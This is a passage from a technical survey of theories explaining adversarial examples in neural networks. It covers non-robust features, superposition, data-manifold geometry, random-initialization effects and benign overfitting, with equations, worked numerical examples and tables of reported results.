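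They rebuilt the training images from the last hidden layer of a robust or an ordinary network, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained with each method and fitted a linear classifier to the learned features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a share of the accuracy the same method achieves when trained on natural images.

| Learning method | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
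|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.51 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images kept 65% of the accuracy in supervised learning but at most 14% with the other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Attacks computed against one kind of learner also rarely fooled another.

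The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper overstates this result. They claimed that supervised networks rely on patterns that predict the labels of new images, and the first row of the table supports this. The other rows are evidence against a stronger reading, that non-robust features are as much a part of being a cat as its ears are. They also suggest that the learning method strongly affects which fragile patterns a network learns, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

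### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the relabelling experiment for a simple network. It has one trained hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular. By an earlier theorem of Frei and colleagues, gradient flow then leads to a network that classifies every input z by the sign of a linear function:

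old(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + … + λₙyₙ(xₙ·z).

The coefficients λ are all positive and of similar size. The best l2 attack of length ε towards a target label t is therefore

δ = εt (λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ) / ‖λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ‖.

It looks like noise, but it is a sum of all the training inputs, each with the sign of its true label. (The perturbation that Vardi and colleagues used to fool every KKT point has the same form.) When a second network trains on the perturbed inputs with their target labels, its decisions follow the sign of

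new(z) = weighted average of tᵢ(xᵢ·z) + ε old(z) / ‖λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ‖.

The first term comes from the mislabelled inputs and the second from the perturbations. If the targets are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. The contributions to the second term all add up, because every perturbation lies along the same line and its sign matches its label.

Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular training inputs of length 100, with equal coefficients λ. A positive test input z of the same length overlaps slightly with every training input, with a dot product of 100 for the positive ones and −100 for the negative ones. The first term is an average of 10,000 numbers of size 100 with random signs, so it is typically about 1 in size. With perturbations of length 0.08, the second term is 8, and the second network classifies z correctly. On an original training input, the first term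 is 1 in size and the second is only 0.08, so the second network gives the wrong label it learned for that input, even though it predicts well elsewhere.

Kumano and colleagues prove that when the targets are random, the two networks agree on almost all inputs as the data and the dimension grow, except on inputs close to a few training examples. The result also holds for perturbations of only a few pixels. A network trained only on random noise with added perturbations can learn to classify natural images.

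The theorem does not explain the more surprising version of the experiment, in which every label is flipped instead of chosen at random. The first term in the example then becomes −100 and outweighs the 8. Kumano and colleagues handle this case only by also assuming that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, something the experiment should help to establish.

The theorem also weakens one inference from the random-target results. It holds for any labels, so perturbations computed from a network that had memorized random labels would pass on that network's rule just as well. A second network can learn from perturbations because they encode the first network's decision rule, and it is accurate on new images because the first network was. The argument doesn't require the pattern to be inherently fragile, and a robust classifier exists for perpendicular inputs. The signed sum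 of training examples is a useful pattern in the data, but gradient descent made the network depend on it.

### Storing more features than dimensions

On another account, adversarial examples arise from how a network represents features. Researchers often describe a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, with its strength given by the dot product of the activations and that direction. A layer with 100 dimensions has at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent 1,000 features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that raising one feature slightly changes the measured strength of others.

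Interference is usually small on natural inputs because few features are active at once. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative, so ten active features of strength 1 would shift the reading of an eleventh by about 0.3. If an attacker can change each of the other 999 features by 0.01 and choose every sign to match the overlap, the shifts add up and move the reading by about 0.8. This perturbation has a length of 0.32, and changing the feature itself by that length would move the reading by only 0.32.

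*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features in superposition when the features are rarely active. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and overlaps between features were on average about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

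Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few active features at a time. The approximation error was lower for adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last ResNet stage, multi-step attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

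The researchers say they know of no other explanation for the lower error, but Ilyas and colleagues' account offers one. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, it has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a by-product. The experiments on small networks avoid this ambiguity when testing whether superposition affects robustness, because the researchers changed superposition first.

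Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could recompute the true class after every attack. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then scores each class. If w_a and w_b are the output weights for two classes and W is the compression matrix, the best l2 attack from class a to class b points along

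Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

When class directions overlap, this changes inputs that belong to neither class. Attacks found by gradient steps matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, but this is expected because the loss gradient in a linear network is nearly the same expression. A more telling result came from giving the network as many dimensions as classes, which made the class directions perpendicular. In that network, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the true class.

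The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations, which pushed all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, raised it to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether overlaps between output weights predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the true and target ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions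 in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not how small the attack can be. At 29 dimensions, attacks still succeeded even though overlaps in the output layer predicted little about them. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, but measuring it requires knowing which features those layers represent. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

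### Conflict and compatibility with the noise claim

The noise claim and the non-robust-features account differ on what a perturbation contains. In the linear example with a million tail features, an attack of length 0.1 moves the signal feature by about 0.01, a hundredth of its standard deviation, and almost all of its length lies along features unrelated to the label. A second model could learn almost nothing about the signal from such perturbations. If fitted noise caused most of the fragility of CIFAR-10 networks, the relabelling experiment should have failed similarly, but the new network reached 43.7% accuracy even though the visible content of every training image pointed to the wrong class.

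The two accounts also disagree about remedies, because correcting every label would leave non-robust features as predictive as before. Networks trained on almost perfectly labelled digits are still fragile, which favours Ilyas and colleagues' account on the benchmarks where most of this research takes place.

The two explanations can both be true of the same network, because they describe different weaknesses. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, fitted noise produces adversarial examples even though the data have no obvious fragile pattern. A network trained on badly labelled photographs could have both weaknesses. The relabelling experiment cannot show how much each contributes, because its 43.7% figure measures how well a network can learn from perturbations, not the share of adversarial examples that non-robust features cause.

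The selection claim fits non-robust features much better. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces a fragile one because a second, non-robust coordinate also predicts the label. Their account describes the pattern in the data, and the selection claim describes why training uses it. Min and Vidal's results show that both matter, since on the same clean clusters a ReLU network relied on fragile class averages and a pReLU network did not. Tsilivis and Kempe also found predictive but fragile parts of the kernel, which are another example of useful patterns that a particular learner uses.

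Superposition can occur without wrong labels or an exact fit, so it is an alternative explanation to the noise claim wherever labels are clean. The weight-decay result makes the superposition account more similar to the selection claim, because a preference for small weights can push a network towards overlapping features even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate. Label noise might increase this overlap if the network has to store extra features to memorize individual mislabelled images, but this is a conjecture.

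## Are networks fragile because training says nothing about inputs away from the data?

Non-robust features are patterns that vary across real images, but a network could also be fragile in directions along which real images hardly vary. Many researchers believe that natural images lie near a data manifold, a low-dimensional set inside the much larger space of possible pixel values. Training determines a network's output on this set, but an attacker can change an image so that it no longer lies there.

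Suppose every input, in training and in use, lies on the plane x₃ = 0 in three-dimensional space, and the label is the sign of x₁. The linear models x₁ and x₁ + 10x₃ have the same output on every such input, so no amount of data from the plane can distinguish them. But to bring the output to zero at (1, 0, 0), an attacker has to move the input by 1 for x₁ and by only about 0.1 for x₁ + 10x₃.

Gradient descent does not remove the extra slope. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The third coordinate of these inputs is zero, so the third weight keeps its starting value. For the same reason, the model trained to output 2 on (1, 1) ends at the fragile weights (101, −99) if gradient descent starts from (100, −100).

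### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe this kind of fragility as a tilt. The boundary of x₁ is perpendicular to the sheet, while that of x₁ + 10x₃ is nearly parallel to it. Real data usually vary a little in most directions, but tilting the boundary can still leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to the sheet's points.

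Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin made 100 × 100 pixel images with a random left half and a right half that was all black or all white, depending on the class. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so an attacker had to turn that half visibly grey to reach the boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images with random pixels, which no rule can classify better than chance. With regularization, the classifier left most of the unavoidable errors uncorrected, and its boundary tilted by only about 3 degrees. Without regularization, it fitted every image, and its boundary tilted by about 87 degrees. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, this tilt brings it about 21 times closer to them. The attacks on this classifier were barely visible and looked like noise.

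This is an example of the noise claim in a linear model. The classifier fits the random images by putting large weights on directions with little variance, much as the minimum-norm interpolator uses its million tail features. On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularization increased the tilt from about 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization and rose as training error approached zero, so this overfitting was not benign.

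Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, but they did not test this. The suggestion fits poorly with the fragility of networks trained on almost perfectly labelled digits. But their experiments show why a penalty on large weights might fail in a deep network. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, a regularized classifier still tilted by 95% of a right angle, although its test error was only 1.2%. The rescaling magnified the pixels that hardly vary, so the classifier could use them without large weights. A deep network's early layers could have the same effect.

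### Weights that training never changes

The digit classifier's output never changed along directions in which the training data do not vary, because those directions cannot help it fit the data. A neural network that starts with random weights can still have an output that changes sharply along them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for a network with m neurons and d input values. The training data lie in a linear subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. Each first-layer weight starts with variance 1/d. Training changes only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

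As in the linear example, training never changes the part of a neuron's weights that is perpendicular to the data. At any input in the subspace that activates k neurons, the output's perpendicular slope is therefore at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The leftover part of each neuron's weights has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and the output weight multiplies this by 1/m. The leftover parts point in random directions, so their squared lengths roughly add up, to kℓ/(md). The bound allows for half of that.

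In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay entirely within those directions, ℓ would be 2,856, and with half the neurons active the slope would be at least 0.48. A two-class network that is 99% confident has an output of about 4.6, so at a constant slope an attack of length 9.5 would cancel it. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs of length about √d, which is 55 here. On that scale, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 on attack length becomes about 2. Leftover weights would make such a network fragile, but this estimate does not explain the smaller attacks that succeed in practice.

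A steep slope does not by itself guarantee an adversarial example, because other neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that one direction works for every input in the subspace: the sum of the leftover weights of the neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum for those with positive ones. Moving a positive input in this direction strengthens the active negative neurons without strengthening any positive ones. Moving a negative input the opposite way has the same effect with the neurons' roles swapped. The proof needs far more perpendicular directions than neurons, so with the CIFAR-10 numbers it covers at most eight neurons.

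In theory, smaller starting weights reduce the perpendicular slope, which is proportional to their size. Weight decay also reduces the slope, because each step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which are common values for image classifiers, the leftover weights shrink to a hundredth of their starting size in about 92,000 steps. With weaker decay or shorter training, most of the leftover weight can remain.

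Melamed and colleagues shrank the first layer's starting weights in three-layer networks. They trained the networks on random points in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data had to be larger to succeed, while attacks within the subspace hardly changed. Because the researchers changed only the starting weights, this is good evidence that those weights caused the difference. But their data lay exactly in a flat subspace. In the original CIFAR-10 images, the 2,856 directions outside the 216 with the most variance each have on average about 1/250 of the variance of those 216, so training does change the weights in those directions, but slowly. Whether a similar theorem holds for curved manifolds is an open problem.

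### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a similar account for curved manifolds and deep networks. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the data manifold, then makes shallow dimples in it so that each training example is on the correct side. This is easier if the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because even a shallow dimple then changes the output a lot. Because the dimples are shallow, an attacker only has to move an image slightly off the manifold to cross the boundary.

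They observed both phases in a two-layer network trained on points on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. The ResNet50 result is weaker evidence because the boundary was already close to the images before training, and a short distance doesn't show what shape the boundary has.

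Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. They modelled the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it. Perpendicular attacks needed to be only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the manifold had to be several times longer. But most directions in image space are perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. Even if the slope of a network's output pointed in a random direction, an attack restricted to k of n dimensions would need to be about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one.

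| Data set | Dimensions of the modelled manifold | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | Expected for a random slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The measured ratios are close to the random ones on the two sets of photographs, and much lower on MNIST. The experiment supports the claim that training leaves the network sensitive to directions the data don't use, but gives little support to the stronger claim that networks develop especially steep slopes there. The manifold model is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report that reconstructed CIFAR-10 images differ from the originals by an average distance of 7.88. Their reconstruction loss implies a distance of only about 0.55, but even this is larger than the 0.30 of a typical unrestricted attack.

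Shamir and colleagues' account of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also has a gap. Suppose the attack pushes cat images slightly below the manifold and guacamole images slightly above it, and a new network trains on these shifted images with the labels swapped. Shamir and colleagues argue that the new network's dimples will be in nearly the same places as the old ones, so it will classify unaltered images correctly. But a flat boundary along the original manifold would separate the shifted images just as well, and it would give no useful answer on unaltered ones. The account therefore lacks a reason why the new network would form dimples. Shamir and colleagues do not think their account necessarily contradicts the one based on non-robust features.

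### Errors on the manifold

Networks can also be fooled by inputs that stay on the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by shifting, stretching and rotating them, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle, though random perturbations of 784-pixel images would do so too. Stutz and colleagues then searched only among valid transformations of each letter. They found adversarial examples that looked like natural variations of the letter, although these were harder to find.

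When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the researchers used adversarial training. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold. This supports the idea that ordinary attacks exploit a weakness that more examples from the manifold do not correct.

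On-manifold errors can be very close to typical inputs if the manifold has many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from typical points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

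Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model that errs on a small share of the sphere must have errors near most points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the model's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from typical points when they all lie in a single cap. In high dimensions, though, even a cap with 1% of the sphere's area reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The networks they trained came close to the bound, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

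This mechanism is much weaker if images vary in few ways. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 5% puts the nearest error about 0.37 of the radius away, which is not a small perturbation. The bound also predicts that robustness improves with accuracy, but Stutz and colleagues found this only for on-manifold attacks.

Other theorems apply the same idea to the whole space of pixel values. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* discusses one by Shafahi and colleagues, which holds even for perfect classifiers. If a classifier assigns less than half of the unit cube to a class, the share of that class's inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable to an l2 attack of length ε is at least

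1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. With U = 1, an attack of length 1 works on at least 99.3% of inputs. But once U exceeds about 145, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Confining a class to half the range in just eight pixel values raises U to at least 256. Measurements in the same paper show that real image classes occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the space as resolution increases. Attacks become easier anyway, so the theorem's assumptions cannot be the reason.

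### How much of image space does a network assign to a class?

Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond the data for images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random pixel values and followed the network's gradient until the network gave one class a probability above 90%. They measured the dimension of the resulting set in two ways. One measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the set's main directions. It equals 2 for two directions of equal variance, but only about 1.2 if one has a tenth of the other's variance. The other measure uses distances between neighbouring samples and underestimates high dimensions.

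| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that an ordinary network assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images that the most robust networks assign to the class | about 250 | about 150 |

Their main comparison is between about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for the network and about 20 for natural images. The two figures use different measures, but the gap is large on either one. They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy fell as the dimension rose. Some of the horses, dogs and deer sampled from a network with 71% robust accuracy were recognizable, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. Samples from the ordinary network looked like noise.

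The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce this dimension, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A direct test would reduce the dimension without training on attacks and check whether robustness improves.

The measured dimension also partly reflects a network's fragility. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples are still nearly random noise, which has close to the maximum dimension. In a robust network, the search must travel farther and add structure to the image. Salvatore and colleagues found that the search travelled farther in networks with lower measured dimensions. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they found about the same dimension for a string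 of meaningless letters as for a description of a bedroom. This suggests that the dimension carries little information about the concept itself.

High dimension alone also doesn't put a set within an attacker's reach. In a simplified model that treats each class as an ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues find that the squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. The distance is then still about 7, while the usual l-infinity attack moves an image by at most 1.7. Strictly speaking, the images people recognize as cats also fill all 3,072 dimensions, because a cat with faint noise on every pixel is still a cat. The result usefully describes how differently networks and people group images, but it comes close to restating adversarial examples rather than explaining them.

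### Separating leftover weights from fitted noise

The theorem of Melamed and colleagues requires neither noisy labels nor an exact fit. Stopping training early would not remove the leftover weights, because they are there from the start. Gilmer and colleagues' results don't depend on memorizing noise either, since their spheres have no wrong labels and their network kept training on new points. With Tanay and Griffin's corrupted images, by contrast, the classifier tilts because it fits noise.

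The explanation closest to the selection claim is leftover weights, the part of the random starting weights that training doesn't change. When the data lie on a flat sheet, they don't determine the network's slope perpendicular to the sheet, so that slope depends on the starting weights. Changing the starting weights can show whether a network is fragile because of leftover weights or because it fitted noise. Weight decay cannot, because it reduces both. The minimum-norm interpolator that Hao and Zhang study starts from zero and so has no leftover weights, but it is still fragile when the labels are noisy. Cleaning the labels would remove that fragility, but it would not remove the leftover weights in a network that starts from random ones.

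If a network without weight decay trains indefinitely on data it can classify perfectly, its weights within the data's subspace grow without limit, so the leftover part outside it becomes negligible in comparison. The fragility that Vardi and colleagues prove for the endpoints of training must therefore have a different cause.

Leftover weights also cannot explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that start from independent random weights have unrelated perpendicular slopes, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 in 2,856 dimensions. Shamir and colleagues say transfer is the main problem their model leaves open. Leftover weights better match Nakkiran's attacks, which were specific to a single training run.

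## Can exact fitting and fragility occur without each other?

Random weights left over from initialization can make a network fragile even if it has fitted no noise. An untrained network is the extreme case, because all its weights are random and it has fitted nothing. If untrained networks are fragile, interpolation is not necessary for fragility. Interpolation is sufficient if no exact fit resists attack, or if training cannot find the ones that do.

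### Fragile before training

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that a small perturbation changes the answer of most ReLU networks with random weights, on most inputs from any distribution. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the perturbation's length is ‖x‖/√d, the root-mean-square of the d values in the input x. For an image with pixel values around one half, this is about 0.5, which is also the usual ℓ² limit for CIFAR-10.

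The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. Suppose x has length √d, and each weight has a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Signals then keep roughly the same size from layer to layer, so the output is a random number of size about 1. The output's slope is at least some constant, and it stays that steep nearby because a short move switches off few neurons. Moving the input against the slope by a constant distance, up to the logarithmic factor, therefore changes the output's sign.

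This proof requires every layer to be much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) relaxes this condition for networks of constant depth by showing that they compute nearly linear functions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes all limits on width and covers many other activations.

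In the newest result, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that one gradient step changes a convolutional network's answer on a given input with probability at least 95%. If most of the input's values are well away from zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of that order to change its answer. The proof requires constant depth, layers that don't widen much and a smooth activation. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU networks, but they conjecture that the result holds for those too.

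An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so changing one does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These theorems are therefore about sensitivity, not adversarial risk. They show that a network can be this sensitive without fitting noise or fitting its training data exactly. They also bear on the selection claim, because they suggest that gradient descent starts from a fragile function and has to remove the fragility to end at a robust one.

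Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d, the theorem's distance scale for random networks, equals 1. Most attacks succeeded at a distance of a few units, so the trained networks were only slightly more robust than the theorem implies for random ones.

### Fragility during ordinary training

The decision boundary of Shamir and colleagues' ResNet50 moved closer to test images within the first few epochs, when a network normally hasn't fitted all its training images. If the exact fit caused most of the fragility, a network should instead be fairly robust until late in training.

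Further training can still make networks more vulnerable. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compares networks at their lowest test loss with the same networks at the end of training, on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The extra training sometimes improved accuracy but significantly increased vulnerability. After about 50 epochs, the slope of the loss kept shrinking on training images but grew on test images.

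That divergence looks like overfitting, but the shrinking slope is weak evidence that the network became smoother around its training images. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss shrinks whenever the network becomes more confident in the correct class, even if its output still changes steeply. The rise in vulnerability on test images is more useful, but it is compatible with both the noise claim and the exact-fit claim because the comparison doesn't separate wrong labels from correct ones.

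The order in which a network learns patterns could also explain the rise. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained a network on images whose robust features pointed to one label and whose non-robust features pointed to another. The network learned the robust features first, then learned the non-robust features and partly forgot the robust ones. Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar order in kernel regression. If this explanation is right, longer training does harm because the network has time to learn useful but fragile patterns, whether or not it ever fits the training data exactly.

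Benz and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it. The similarity fell during ordinary training and stayed close to 1 during adversarial training. They treat it as a measure of how robust the learned features are, but it is always 1 for a linear classifier, even a very fragile one like Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s.

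Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. They trained networks with and without batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images.

| Data set and network | Batch normalization | Accuracy without attack | l-infinity attack of 1/255 | l2 attack of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG16 | no | 95.8% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | yes | 96.4% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
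| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | no | 92.2% | 49.3% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | yes | 95.6% | 36.4% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | no | 71.6% | 2.2% | 28.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | yes | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

These attacks are weak, with an l-infinity limit of a single colour step, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Batch normalization made every one of these networks more accurate and less robust. Networks like these usually fit all of CIFAR-10's training labels with or without batch normalization. If these did, the selection claim can explain the gap between 49.3% and 36.4% but exact fitting cannot, because a change of architecture led training to a more fragile fit of the same data.

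Something similar happens with accidental damage to images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that a network's first layers respond most consistently to noise and blur early in training. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. This doesn't show that early freezing would help against attacks, which are chosen to exploit the particular network.

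### Models that see each example about once

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres, using a stream of new, correctly labelled points. The network still made errors close to typical points. A model has little opportunity to memorize an example it sees only once, so this is a clear case of fragility without memorization.

Large language models are the most important practical case of fragility without exact fitting. Developers often show them most of their training text only once or a few times. The next word is rarely certain, so the loss stays well above zero and the models do not interpolate. Attackers can still make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse by adding text to the request.

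This is weaker evidence against the noise and exact-fit claims than it first appears. A long added string is not a small perturbation in the sense used for images. Models also learn to refuse mainly during a later stage of training, on a much smaller set of examples that they may fit closely. A fair test would compare attacks on the model before and after that stage, using a task the model could already do beforehand.

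Image-text models allow a closer comparison, since attackers can change pixels by small amounts, and small changes do fool them. But training can still repeat a large data set. CLIP's developers went through its 400 million image-text training pairs 32 times. Its fragility shows that web-scale data doesn't prevent adversarial examples, but memorization could still contribute to them.

### Exact fits that resist attack

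Exact fitting does not always cause fragility, even when labels are noisy. The one-neuron-per-example network fits perpendicular data robustly, and the classifier in Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 4 fits noisy labels with almost no adversarial risk. But both are constructions, and ordinary training may never find them. For regression in a fixed dimension, Peng and Yang prove that every exact fit to noisy labels loses some robustness.

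Adversarial training can find such fits on some kinds of data. Chen and colleagues study linear classifiers, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) studies two-layer networks. In both, each input is μ or −μ, depending on its class, plus random noise spread over all dimensions, and a small share of the labels are wrong.

For example, suppose there are 100 training inputs in 20,000 dimensions, μ has length 10, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and 10 of the labels are wrong. One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). This average equals 0.8μ plus averaged noise of length about 14, and its total length is about 16.

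This classifier fits the wrong labels. A mislabelled input contributes its own squared length divided by 100, or about 201, to the score for its wrong label. The other inputs subtract about 81, leaving about 120. An attack of length 1 can lower the score by at most 16, so the classifier still fits the wrong label under attack.

It also predicts well. New inputs score about 80 on average for their true class, with a standard deviation of 16. An attack of length 1 lowers the average to 64, and the classifier still gets only about one new input in 20,000 wrong. The boundary is about 4.9 from a typical input. It would be 5.8 away if all the training labels were right, and 10 away for the best possible classifier. The wrong labels reduce this model's robustness, but much less than the high dimension and the small training set do.

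Wang and colleagues prove that adversarial training can also drive a two-layer network's error on attacked training inputs to zero while its error on attacked test inputs comes close to the share of wrong labels. No classifier can do better, because the same share of test labels is wrong. In their simulations with 100 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the error on attacked test inputs settled near 10%.

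They question Chen and colleagues' earlier claim of benign overfitting because the proof does not show that the linear classifier fits the attacked training inputs. However, training error did reach zero in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

The conditions are strict. The share of wrong labels must be below an unspecified constant, and the attack must be short compared with μ. Against an attack as long as μ, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, because the attack can erase the signal. The dimension must also be at least of order n², where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n² is 2.5 billion.

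The effect of an attack also depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the attack. In the classification example, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so any accurate linear classifier must keep its boundary several units from a typical input. An attack of length 1 moves an input by only one standard deviation. In the earlier regression example with a million tail features, each feature had a standard deviation of 0.001, so an attack of length 0.1 moved an input by 100 standard deviations. Fitted noise can therefore be harmless under attack in the first model and disastrous in the second. Real images also have many directions of low variance, so the harmless case is less likely for them.

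A similar theorem now covers a simplified vision transformer. These networks divide an image into patches and use attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, one patch carries a class signal of length ‖μ‖ and the rest are noise. The result depends on the attack length τ, measured per patch:

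- If τ is below about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training.
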